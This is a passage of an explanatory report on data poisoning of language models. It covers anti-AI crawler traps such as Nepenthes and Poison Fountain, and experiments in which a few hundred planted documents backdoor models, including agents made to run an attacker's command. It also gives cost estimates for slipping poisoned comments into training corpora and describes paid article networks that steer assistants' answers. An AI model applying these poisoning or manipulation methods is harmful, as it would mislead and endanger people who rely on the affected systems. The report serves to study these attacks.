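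Some site owners who don't block AI crawlers would like to. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share work online, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading an explanation, three quarters of those artists said they would probably use it. Many couldn't, because their web host controls the file. Squarespace, a popular host, offered a simple button for refusing AI crawlers, but only 17% of the artists' sites there had it switched on. Owners with little technical help are also likely to struggle with comment spam, so some of the pages most exposed to planted text may be open to AI crawlers only because nobody has changed the settings.

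Respecting publishers' choices can remove a lot of good material. It cut the pool of questions for SimpleQA Verified, a factual test for language models, from 2,664 to 1,855, a loss of 30%. Factual questions tend to rely on reputable sources, which block more often, so the loss would probably be smaller for the web as a whole. It could still be serious for a training corpus if the missing pages were the ones that contradicted a false claim, because a poisoner would then face less competition without planting more text.

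## Site owners who serve false text to AI crawlers

Some owners who can't keep AI crawlers out, or don't trust robots.txt to do it, give them worthless text instead. Some want to enforce a rule, so they serve the text only to crawlers that break it. Others want to make crawling more expensive. A few want to sabotage language models, whether or not the crawlers obey. The best-known projects mix these aims, and some would continue even if every crawler obeyed.

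### Nonsense behind a nofollow link

Heydon Pickering, who writes about web design, describes one such project in Heydon Works' *Poisoning Well*. Pickering objects that AI companies train on work that isn't theirs, and that authors can't easily refuse without also hiding the work from human readers. Pickering has little faith in robots.txt. Even if the known AI crawlers respected it, an owner would have to keep adding names as new companies appeared.

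Pickering published a second copy of each article with many words swapped for random ones. One sentence in a copy reads, "All programming is sternly open but wide-eyed programming embraces functions." Each original links to its copy with a nofollow link, and a notice tells human readers that the copy is nonsense.

The scheme relies on Google's crawler ignoring the nofollow link and AI crawlers following it. Google's crawler may follow it anyway, because Google now treats nofollow as only a hint. Pickering also used robots.txt to block Googlebot from the copies, and that block is probably what protects the site's search ranking.

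The second assumption is wrong for Common Crawl's CCBot, which would find the copies only through an ordinary link from somewhere else. But the robots.txt rule that Pickering describes applies only to Googlebot, so another company's AI crawler could obey robots.txt, follow the nofollow link and collect the nonsense. The trap would then punish that company for crawling the copies, which nofollow doesn't prohibit.

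Pickering reports no effect on any model and wonders whether the method works at all. Pickering hopes that if many writers did the same, gibberish would appear in chatbots' answers and companies would reconsider ignoring nofollow. A company would do so only if it noticed the gibberish and traced it to the links its crawler had followed.

### Mazes that waste crawlers' time

In January 2025 a pseudonymous programmer, Aaron B, released Nepenthes, named after a carnivorous plant. The program produces an endless series of slow-loading pages that link only to more of the same. It chooses each word based on which words tend to follow one another in a sample of real writing, so short phrases sound natural but the page as a whole means nothing. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of such tools and the Reddit communities that discuss them, quotes a page that mentions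 "the Red Sox against the Dutch".

404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* describes how site owners can use the program defensively, to bury their real pages among so many fake ones that a crawler is unlikely to reach them. Owners with computing power to spare can also use it offensively, to waste AI companies' resources and fill their storage with junk. Reports of crawlers swamping websites prompted Aaron B to release it. Anthropic's scraper, for instance, had hit the repair company iFixit's site more than a million times in a day. Aaron B was also angry about "oligarchs" and the state of the internet, and wanted to cause "real pain to those above".

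Aaron B said that crawlers had hit the maze millions of times. When someone claiming to run an AI company called such traps easy to avoid, Aaron B replied that even Google had not avoided this one. If the maze is meant to punish crawlers that disobey robots.txt, catching Google's is a doubtful success, since Google says its search crawler respects the file. Zhang and colleagues found that robots.txt on the developer's own site does not block crawlers from the maze, so a crawler can get lost there without breaking any rule.

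A similar program, iocaine, stands between a website and its visitors, sending garbage to suspected AI crawlers and the real pages to everyone else. Its author, Gergely Nagy, told Open Source Security (2026) that the name comes from an undetectable poison in *The Princess Bride*, because only crawlers are supposed to encounter the garbage. The notes for version 1.0.0 describe it as "purely about generating garbage". Those for version 3.5.1 present it mainly as a way to reduce the load that crawlers put on a server, though they keep the slogan "The deadliest poison known to AI". The pages Zhang and colleagues generated with it had titles, labels and links but no article text, so a model could learn very little from them.

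Iocaine wastes requests from at least a simple crawler. Zhang and colleagues ran one on iocaine and on an ordinary site with similar pages. The crawler ran out of new pages on the ordinary site after 395 requests. On iocaine, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests.

Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth wastes crawlers' time but isn't a form of data poisoning. *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (Cloudflare, 2025) describes the tool, which customers can switch on for free. When Cloudflare detects a bot that seems to be ignoring "no crawl" requests, it shows the bot hidden links to pages that an AI model wrote in advance. The text is mostly about science and unrelated to the customer's site, and Cloudflare made sure it was accurate to avoid spreading misinformation.

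The maze also helps Cloudflare identify bots. People can't see the links, and Cloudflare reasons that nobody would read four pages deep into such material, so any visitor that does is almost certainly a program. The product's documentation, *AI Labyrinth*, adds that the links are marked nofollow and that bots respecting no-crawl instructions will ignore them. Cloudflare records the details of bots that follow the links and uses them to protect other customers who block AI bots. It prefers this to blocking a scraper immediately, because a blocked operator would know to try something else.

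It is hard to say how much any of this costs an AI company. For *Feeding the Crawlers*, Silvers (2026) set up a website to attract crawlers. The site was for a fictional company, had tens of billions of possible pages, and did nothing to slow or block bots. It served a billion requests in five months, including 248 million from Alibaba's Qwen crawler and 151 million from OpenAI's GPTBot. Because the site allowed crawling, the results don't show whether crawlers obey publishers' restrictions, but they do show that large companies' crawlers will keep collecting worthless pages for months.

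Silvers's billion requests over five months are still a small amount for the industry. Cloudflare was already seeing more than 50 billion requests a day from AI crawlers in March 2025, or about a billion every half hour. Running a maze also burdens the site owner. Traffic to Silvers's site peaked at around 1,500 requests a second, and the Qwen crawler overwhelmed the server, which ran on donated computing power.

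### Poison Fountain

The people behind Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, openly want to damage AI. Their website, quoted in Landymore (2026), *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, calls machine intelligence "a threat to the human species" and says they want to "inflict damage" on it. A member told The Register that others in the project worked for major US AI companies. The same person argued that "What's left is weapons" because nothing could stop a technology that had already spread worldwide.

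The project gives site owners an endless supply of faulty material to pass on to crawlers. Landymore describes it as code with logic errors and other bugs. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 samples in August 2026 and found that about half were text, most of it resembling technical documentation. They checked 322 samples by hand and found at least one fault in 68% of them, such as a software function that doesn't exist or a baseball team called the Fort Worth Astros. They found no faults in the rest.

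Poison Fountain doesn't depend on any publisher signal. A crawler that requests robots.txt from the project's server receives more generated text instead. Site owners who pass on the material may choose to send it only to crawlers that have broken a rule, but an owner who considers AI a threat to humanity has no reason to exclude crawlers that follow the rules.

### How many owners take part

Judging from Reddit, few site owners serve false text to AI crawlers. Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 posts from 25 communities about AI and identified 3,312 that proposed or discussed a specific action against it. Only 151 of these concerned data poisoning, and 64 concerned mazes. Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts in the project's forum. The researchers examined 45 discussions of Poison Fountain more closely, and about 12 included a claim that someone was using it.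 By comparison, more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. Some owners may set traps without telling anyone, since a secret trap is harder to avoid.

Some of the material has reached Common Crawl. Zhang and colleagues looked for pages from eight sites that Reddit users had identified as serving generated text. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three of them: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's home-made maze and 14 from Poison Fountain. Two other sites, both run by iocaine's developer, contributed another 4,353 documents.

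The tools' makers owned all of these sites. The researchers also checked one independent site that used Poison Fountain, and Common Crawl had no record of it. The captures therefore show that a crawler will store this kind of text, but not that ordinary site owners have contributed any. The researchers found one Nepenthes page in the parts of FineWeb they searched, which contained more than 443 million documents.

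### What obedience would change

If every crawler followed publisher signals, AI Labyrinth would trap none of them, and none would read Pickering's nonsense. Pickering's complaint would remain, however, because a company that obeys nofollow can still train on the real article. The new shared robots.txt name for AI training would do more to address that complaint, provided companies beyond its four backers also honoured it.

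If crawlers obeyed requests to stay away, site owners would have much less reason to use iocaine or Nepenthes defensively. Those who only want lower server bills could ask crawlers not to visit. This would matter less to someone as angry at the technology industry as Aaron B, who could leave the maze open to crawlers, as the developer's own site already does.

Poison Fountain would continue even if crawlers obeyed site owners' rules, because its organizers object to AI itself and could put faulty code on pages that crawlers are allowed to visit. Of these projects, it also serves the material that is easiest to mistake for something useful, so obedience would do least to stop the most carefully made poison. Poison Fountain might still lose some helpers. It relies on other people's websites, and some of their owners may care more about crawling than about AI's effect on humanity, though nobody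 seems to have asked them.

### Poisoning as protest

Three academics at Monash University argue in Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) that poisoning may be justified where legal business practices cause serious injustice. They compare it to sabotage by workers, such as hotel staff putting salt in sugar bowls. They accept that it may break computer misuse laws in the United States or Britain, but much civil disobedience also breaks the law. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who thought civil disobedience could help stabilize a constitutional system.

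Rawls also thought civil disobedience had to be public because it appeals to the community's sense of justice. Pickering's project comes fairly close to meeting this condition, since it appears under the author's name and includes an explanation of what it does. A poison that works only if nobody detects it is harder to defend on these grounds. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that people can manipulate AI models but doubts that doing so counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

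A more practical objection is that the harm may fall on other people. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that specialized systems in hospitals and banks may be more exposed than the big chatbots, because they often use narrower data and have fewer security checks. The Monash academics concede that people trust AI systems too much, so a poisoned one could add to the harms that the protesters oppose.

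False text can harm people who later rely on the model, such as patients and programmers, even though they never ignored a site's signal. An owner can fairly tell an AI company that it would not have received the false text if it had respected the signal, but that does not justify harming those users. Cloudflare largely avoids this problem by serving true text.

Small developers may also suffer more than large ones because they often build on Common Crawl or FineWeb and have less money to clean their data or license better data. Zhang and colleagues found the generated text in both datasets, but they could not have found it in a private corpus, so large companies may have collected plenty of it too.

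Critics also expect companies to filter out the gibberish, and protesters disagree about this. Zhang and colleagues found 16 Reddit discussions in which people expected filters to catch the output of such tools and 11 in which people expected it to get through. The public filters that the researchers tested removed nearly all the Nepenthes pages but kept most of Poison Fountain's code, so both groups were partly right. Filtering doesn't stop an owner who only wants to raise a crawler's costs, because it happens after the crawler has fetched the page.

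False text can't hurt bystanders such as hospital patients if every developer filters it out. The worry about them is strongest if large companies filter well and small ones don't, because poisoning would then mostly hurt people the protesters had no quarrel with.

So far, nobody appears to have shown that text from any of these projects changed a trained model. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on it. United Nations University's *Beyond robot.txt* suggests that gibberish from mazes could degrade training data and perhaps even lead to "model collapse", but this hasn't been measured. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that Poison Fountain was inspired by research in which a small amount of malicious data was enough to affect a model.

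The Monash academics cite a finding that 250 poisoned documents could compromise a model of any size. That overstates the result, which covered models of up to 13 billion parameters and concerned a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. Documents that plant a backdoor all train the model to give the same response, whereas Poison Fountain introduces different errors each time. None of the faults that Zhang and colleagues confirmed by hand appeared more than once in their 2,000 samples. The material might still make a model slightly worse at programming, but the backdoor result is poor evidence that a few hundred samples would be enough to do so.

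In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search answers falsely reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This was the clearest visible success for anti-AI poisoners, though it didn't involve site owners or an ignored publisher signal. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, Dellinger (2026) attributes the error partly to a Reddit group that had been posting invented stories about J.D. Vance and rabies, and partly to the AI muddling its sources. The group had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The false story could have reached the answers through retrieval alone, without being in the training data.

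## Experiments on poisoning: how much is needed and whether it gets in

The claim that 250 documents can compromise a model refers to documents already in the training corpus. Text planted on the web may not all get that far. Researchers have mostly studied how much poison is needed separately from how much gets in. In some experiments, they mix poison into a corpus and train a model on it. In others, they follow planted text through crawling and filtering. Combining the results gives a rough idea of how many pages a poisoner would have to post on, although the number depends heavily on what the poisoner wants the model to do.

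### How many documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule of thumb, so the smallest got 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text and repeated each combination of model size and poison count three times. Including some extra runs on half or twice as much text, they trained 72 models.

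Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted a model that wrote normally until it saw the trigger and then produced gibberish. They checked this with perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the writing had noticeably broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack did not work.

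The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Earlier researchers had assumed that a poisoner needs a fixed share of the corpus, in which case poisoning the largest model would have required over 20 times as many documents as poisoning the smallest.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the extra clean text. Another likely reason is that the clean text doesn't contain the trigger. If a phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, training on billions of other documents doesn't teach the model that something else should follow it. This doesn't apply to a brand name, which many other people write about.

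In a second experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. To save money, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They found the same pattern when they poisoned the later training that teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little difference.

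The behaviours tested were narrow. A model that produces gibberish or German after a secret phrase hasn't learned a false claim, and its output has no value as advertising. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours might need more data. The poison also went straight into the corpus without filtering, and the largest model was small compared with commercial chatbots.

Poison can also make a model worse in general, without any trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured that kind of damage. They trained models with various shares of random poison and compared their perplexity on clean text with that of unpoisoned models. If ε is the share of poison and Δ the relative rise in perplexity, the results roughly followed

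Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. There was no sign of a small fixed number of documents that suddenly did the job. Halder and colleagues varied the share within a fixed amount of training, so they didn't test whether the same number of bad pages does less harm in a bigger corpus. It seems likely, though, because every extra clean page gives the model more correct text to learn from.

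### Whether the effect survives later training

After this first stage, called pretraining, developers train the model further before releasing it. They usually start with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and then use preference training, in which it learns from pairs of answers that a person or another model has ranked. Either of these later stages might remove what a poisoner planted.

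Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), a year before the 250-document result. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Of those tokens, 0.1%, or 100 million, were poison, about 240 times as many as Souly and colleagues used. Three of the four attacks used a trigger to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model prefer one product to another or get a factual comparison wrong, such as whether California is larger than Texas.

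Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after both later stages. The exception was the attack meant to produce harmful answers, which left the models no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. The gibberish attack still worked with a hundredth of the poison. Zhang, Rando and colleagues did not try smaller amounts for the attack on product preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how little poison is enough for the attack that a spammer or a brand would care about most. They also judged success by which of two ready-made answers the model gave a higher probability. A model can favour HP over Epson on that test without recommending HP printers more often.

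More recent work has moved from chatbots to agents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, and planted a backdoor that made them run a command chosen by the attacker. The backdoor survived instruction tuning, preference training and a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts with one type of trigger and 10.5% with a harder type. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower. The attack worked better on larger models.

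In that experiment, 0.1% came to roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, the harder trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. That success rate might satisfy a criminal trying to take over someone's computer, but it would be worth much less to a company that wanted recommendations. Clearly, 250 documents are not always enough to change a model.

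Later training can also remove a backdoor altogether. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor planted by poisoning 2% of the instruction-tuning examples. It had a success rate above 90% until clean preference training deactivated it. The same kind of training left the backdoor almost unchanged in the agents that Hu and colleagues trained. It is hard to say which result is more typical because the two experiments differ in many ways, including the stage at which the poison was added.

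### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

All of these researchers put the poison into the corpus themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) had described two ways an outsider could do it, both relying on known sources.

The first attack targeted collections of captioned pictures. Their publishers released lists of web addresses instead of the pictures, so each user had to download the pictures from those addresses. Some of the domains had since expired, and anyone could buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses. For $60, someone could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of a collection such as LAION-400M. Carlini and colleagues bought a few domains to count the downloads, but served no pictures. They put a robots.txt file on the domains to keep ordinary crawlers away, and expected it to have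 little effect on their count because the programs that download these collections ignore it. Even if those programs obeyed robots.txt, that wouldn't stop a real attacker, because whoever buys a domain also writes its robots.txt file.

The second way used the copies that Wikipedia publishes on a regular schedule, which many builders download instead of crawling the site. Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict when a given article would be copied. An edit made just beforehand would stay in the copy even if volunteers removed it from the live page minutes later, so spam that lasts 93 seconds on Wikipedia could remain in training data for years.

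The researchers looked for signs that anyone had exploited the expired domains and found none. After they warned the publishers of ten datasets, six added a check that each downloaded file matches the original. Neither poisoning method would help someone spread text across thousands of unrelated sites, as comment spam does.

### From a comment to a training corpus

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed the route that the pharmacy comment would take. They split the inclusion probability into three parts:

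P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment extracted) × P(page passes filters)

For the first part, they scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl dump of December 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them.

They estimated the second part without posting anything on other people's sites. They replaced the real comments in saved copies of the pages with planted ones, each a short question and answer averaging 37.5 words. Then they ran an extraction program that the builders of several open corpora use. The program kept 71.9% of the planted comments and discarded the rest along with menus and other clutter.

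For the third part, they used the filters from Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models. General rules about length, repetition and the like let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the tests for English, and 47.1% of what remained passed a program that scores quality. Multiplying the three gives about 5.5%. The whole chain is then

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, a poisoner would have to try

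250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

At the illustrative price of $0.0001 per post, that would cost $19. If the real price were a hundred times higher, the total would still be only $1,900.

The 190,000 are crawled pages of every kind, and only about 6,500 of them would have a comment section. Once a comment is on a page, it has about a one in 25 chance of reaching the corpus, close to the one in 26 for Olmo 3's documents in general.

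Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, slightly more often than pages with planted comments, but Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant. They also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, which did not significantly improve survival. These results make sense because the filters mostly judge the page around the comment, so a good blog gets a short comment through. Links in comments used to benefit from a blog's standing in much the same way.

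Publisher signals would have done little to change these odds. Sites that disallow Common Crawl's crawler should already have been missing from the sample. In a larger count by Graf and colleagues, WordPress, which helped to launch nofollow, ran on 85% of the pages with comment systems. But nofollow marks links, and the kind of comment they planted doesn't need one.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of crawled pages is a larger share than Wikipedia's 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. A poisoner would reach 0.13% only by commenting on every crawled page that has comments. The comparison shows how much space third-party content takes up in a corpus, but it gives little evidence of what one person could achieve.

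### What the estimate leaves out

The biggest omission is whether a submitted comment would appear on the page. Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test copies of WordPress, with settings that let anyone comment. The calculation treats every page with comments as open to the poisoner, but in their larger count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems (23%) accepted comments from people without an account. If the poisoner could use only those, the figure of 190,000 pages would rise to more than 800,000.

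A spam filter or moderator may block a post even if the form is open. In the Curtin University experiment with the posting program XRumer, about 12% of attempted posts on blogs and forums appeared publicly. Applying that rate to the original estimate gives about 1.6 million pages. Multiplying the two corrections would be wrong because some of the failed attempts were probably on sites that required an account. The experiment is also old, and its posts contained obvious pharmacy links. A plain sentence about a product might get past more moderators.

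A poisoned comment must also still be on the page when Common Crawl returns, and a dataset builder must then use that crawl. Graf and colleagues started with pages that Common Crawl had already saved, so their estimate does not account for this timing. Repeated crawls of the same page may partly make up for this.

The estimate also covers only one set of filters. In their study of anti-AI tools, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran 1,904 unfiltered pages through reproductions of three other pipelines. The C4 rules kept 15.3% of the pages, the FineWeb rules 8.7%, and the rules for DCLM, another open corpus, 0.2%. If pages with comments passed at the same rates, the 190,000 would become about 67,000 for C4, 120,000 for FineWeb and 5 million for DCLM. The DCLM figure is very uncertain because 0.2% of the sample is only about four pages. Still, a poisoner who doesn't know which filters a company uses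 could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

The odds of passing the filters also depend on the type of text. Poison Fountain's faulty prose passed C4's rules 50.8% of the time and DCLM's 0.1% of the time. Poison Fountain's faulty code passed a public pipeline for code 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary files from GitHub, a code-sharing site. Builders of code datasets mostly take files from such sites, so someone would have to upload the faulty code there first.

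Finally, the calculation combines results for two very different kinds of poison. The documents that made models produce gibberish averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has perhaps 50. Nobody has shown that 250 comments of that length can plant a backdoor. The 190,000 figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for getting 250 comments into one particular corpus, but a poor one for changing a model.

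### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues found that advertising doesn't work for poisoning text, even though anyone can buy space on other people's pages through an automated exchange. They examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's saved pages, and none held a text advertisement. Almost 93% were empty containers, because a browser has to fetch the advertisement and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't.

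The researchers then opened 10,000 of the pages in a real browser, so that the advertisements loaded. About three quarters of the advertising slots filled with separate frames whose contents neither the page nor an extraction program working on it can read. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but this was Google's own topic suggestions and stray bits of code. They left out sponsored articles and other advertising that a site's owner places directly, so their result doesn't apply to those.

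Poison can face another obstacle after filtering, because some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues planted it in pages that had passed the filters and asked a model to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

The crude forms of poison almost disappeared. Random characters after a trigger survived in 1.2% of documents, and repeated instructions in 1.0%. In the documents meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, the harmful answer survived 70% of the time but the trigger only 6.7%, so most of them could no longer have taught the model to link the two. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%, because a good paraphrase keeps a sentence's meaning, and that meaning is what someone promoting a product wants the model to learn.

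Rewriting is therefore a much better defence against backdoors than against promotion or false claims. It would remove backdoors, for which 250 documents are enough, but keep most promotion and false claims. Nobody knows how many documents those require.

### Why a brand preference is harder to plant

Graf and colleagues then trained models on data with planted preferences for certain companies. They chose three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote 60 short texts for each pair, all favouring the first company. Of each 60, they used 40 for poisoning and kept 20 for testing. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. They scored each model by how often it assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

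With 0.1% poison, the largest model went from 52.5% to 71.5% before instruction tuning, a shift of 19 points. After instruction tuning on clean data, the shift was 2.6 points. When the planted texts had no question and answer labels, and so looked more like ordinary comments, this model's shift was 18.2 points before tuning and disappeared afterwards. With only 20 test texts for each pair, a difference of two or three points could easily be chance.

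The table shows the shifts in percentage points for some of the models, with the amount of poison calculated from the size of each corpus.

| Model size | Share of poison | Amount of poison | Base model | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 0.26 million tokens | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 0.28 million tokens | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million tokens | +18.6 | +7.4 |
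| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million tokens | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 0.52 million tokens | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million tokens | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, similar amounts of poison had similar effects on the 65-million-parameter and 709-million-parameter models, even though the larger one was trained on eleven times as much clean text. This resembles the result for backdoors. But the clean models scored close to 50%, so they showed little preference for either company to begin with. A poisoner attacking a market leader that millions of people have praised would probably need more poison.

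There is also no clear threshold. The largest model received 100 times as much poison in the last row as in the row above, but its shift after tuning grew by only 0.3 points. At about 50 tokens per comment, 52 million tokens is roughly a million comments in the finished corpus. If one comment in 25 gets through, someone would have to place about 26 million on the web. By contrast, 250 comments would contain about 12,500 tokens, less than half the smallest amount that Graf and colleagues tested. That smallest amount moved the smallest model by three points before tuning and 1.8 points afterwards.

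Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that planted preferences persisted through instruction tuning and preference training in larger models. The two studies used different poison, corpora and tuning data, so the weak effect at 1.3 billion parameters may not hold in other settings. In the models Graf and colleagues trained, however, tuning erased a larger share of the effect as model size increased, the opposite of what happened with the agents' backdoor.

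Tuning may affect a planted recommendation more than a backdoor because it trains the model directly on answering ordinary questions. Clean examples never contain the backdoor's secret trigger, so they may leave the model's response to it unchanged. But they include many requests for advice and comparisons, even if none mention the planted brand.

*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) shows how much a recommendation can change without any text about the brand. Parikh asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product. The models usually answered Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick. The brand picked most often differed from the brand named most often in 26 of the 42 categories.

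Parikh then examined three open models at each stage of their training. Before tuning, the models already tended to associate the recommended brand with sentences that give advice. Instruction tuning had little effect on which brand they chose. Preference training shifted their choices towards the brand that models in general recommend, by 24, 16 and 11 points. Yet among the 260,000 pairs of answers used in this training for one model, the preferred answer named that brand in only three relevant cases.

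The likely source of the shift is the model that ranks the answers. In the one case where Parikh could test this, preference training moved the choices 8 points towards brands that the ranking model recommends. The three open models come from the same laboratory and share much of their training recipe, so the shift may happen at a different stage in other models. But Graf and colleagues stopped after instruction tuning, so their 2.6-point effect would still have had to persist through a later stage that moved Parikh's models by 11 to 24 points for reasons unrelated to any planted text.

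A million comments praising Nike might therefore make a model mention Nike more readily without making it recommend Nike. Planted text is more likely to help a little-known brand become a candidate for recommendation. Whether the model then recommends it depends on training that the poisoner can't see or influence.

The question the user asks matters too. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) found that models overwhelmingly favoured well-known brands when the products were otherwise identical. Those brands no longer dominated once the products differed in quality, and product features then explained 82% of the variation in recommendations. A planted preference should likewise matter most when a model has no other basis for choosing, which may often be the case for pharmacies that sell the same pills.

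## Paid and political content aimed at AI answers

If an AI assistant searches the web before it answers, a company can influence it without getting text into a training corpus. A few articles in the right places may be enough, and they can work within days. Writing and placing content so that AI systems cite or recommend it is called generative engine optimization (GEO). The research firm iiMedia puts China's 2025 GEO market at 34.9 billion yuan (about $5.1 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*. GEO includes harmless work, such as making a product page clearer, so not all of that money paid for manipulation.

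Most of the evidence about GEO comes from the pages that assistants cite. A citation shows that a system retrieved a page while answering, but not that anyone trained a model on it.

### A network with almost no readers

In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced one GEO operation from the accounts that publish its articles to the answers that cite them. They ordered two articles about an invented company from a commercial vendor, then started their trace from the accounts that published them on Bilibili, a video and article platform, and 360kuai, a news service.

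A paid article has to name the client, so the researchers collected other clients' names from the accounts' articles, searched for those names to find more accounts, and repeated the process. They also searched Baijiahao, the search company Baidu's self-publishing platform. They counted a recently active account as part of the network if it wrote for several clients, shared a title with another account promoting the same client, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

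This produced 3,755 accounts. Tang and colleagues analysed 1,985 of them and counted 466,357 paid articles, which they call placements. They are certain of payment only for the two articles they ordered. An identified client's name appears in the title of 11% of the placements, and the researchers classified the others by their wording or the account's history. A human checker agreed with the labels for 89% of 153 articles.

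The researchers call their totals lower bounds because they could find only accounts whose titles contained a name they had searched for. But the totals may also include some ordinary accounts. In a check of 72 accounts, the rule accepted 60 of the 65 that a human assigned to the network and five of the seven that the human considered ordinary.

The timing of the posts is better evidence of coordination. For the typical lesser-known client on Bilibili, accounts posted about the client in the same week as another account in 61.5% of their active weeks, compared with 29.4% if the timing had been random. Some pairs of accounts on different platforms also regularly published the same titles, a median of 32 minutes apart.

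Among lesser-known clients, 96% of placements promoted ordinary goods and services, such as bicycles, skincare and loans, whereas earlier search spam mostly promoted gambling, counterfeits and unlicensed drugs. The network's business is more respectable, but a biased ranking of liver tablets or stock advisers can still do harm.

The median network account on Bilibili had nine followers. Many accounts used names that sounded like news outlets, and 68% of those outside the car trade published a placement as their first article. On these accounts, "listicles", articles that rank products or answer a question such as which brand to buy, grew from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Chinese assistants were adding web search around the same time. With so few followers, the accounts must have depended on search engines and assistants to find their articles.

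A campaign for one bicycle maker consisted of 1,185 articles from 188 accounts. Many of the articles described the industry as "one king and four queens", with the client as king. When the researchers asked for a ranking of road-bike brands, Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, repeated this hierarchy in two of three answers. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

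### What the clients got

Tang and colleagues put nine questions about products and services to nine assistants, usually three times each, and traced the pages that the answers cited. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the 1,580 pages they could retrieve. The figure rose to 7.2% with likely copies on other sites, and to 20% with every page that named the client, though that includes genuine coverage. The researchers chose questions that the network's articles were written to answer, so these figures don't measure its share of AI citations in general.

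They then asked questions about 14 other clients with long-running campaigns. Eight assistants gave 334 usable answers, of which 52% named the client and 68% named a leading brand in the same category. The table combines the two sets of questions.

| Assistant | Cited pages by network accounts | Cited pages, broadest count | Answers naming client | Answers naming leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin | 18% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
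| Metaso | 5% | 25% | – | – |
| Gemini | 2% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao | 0% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
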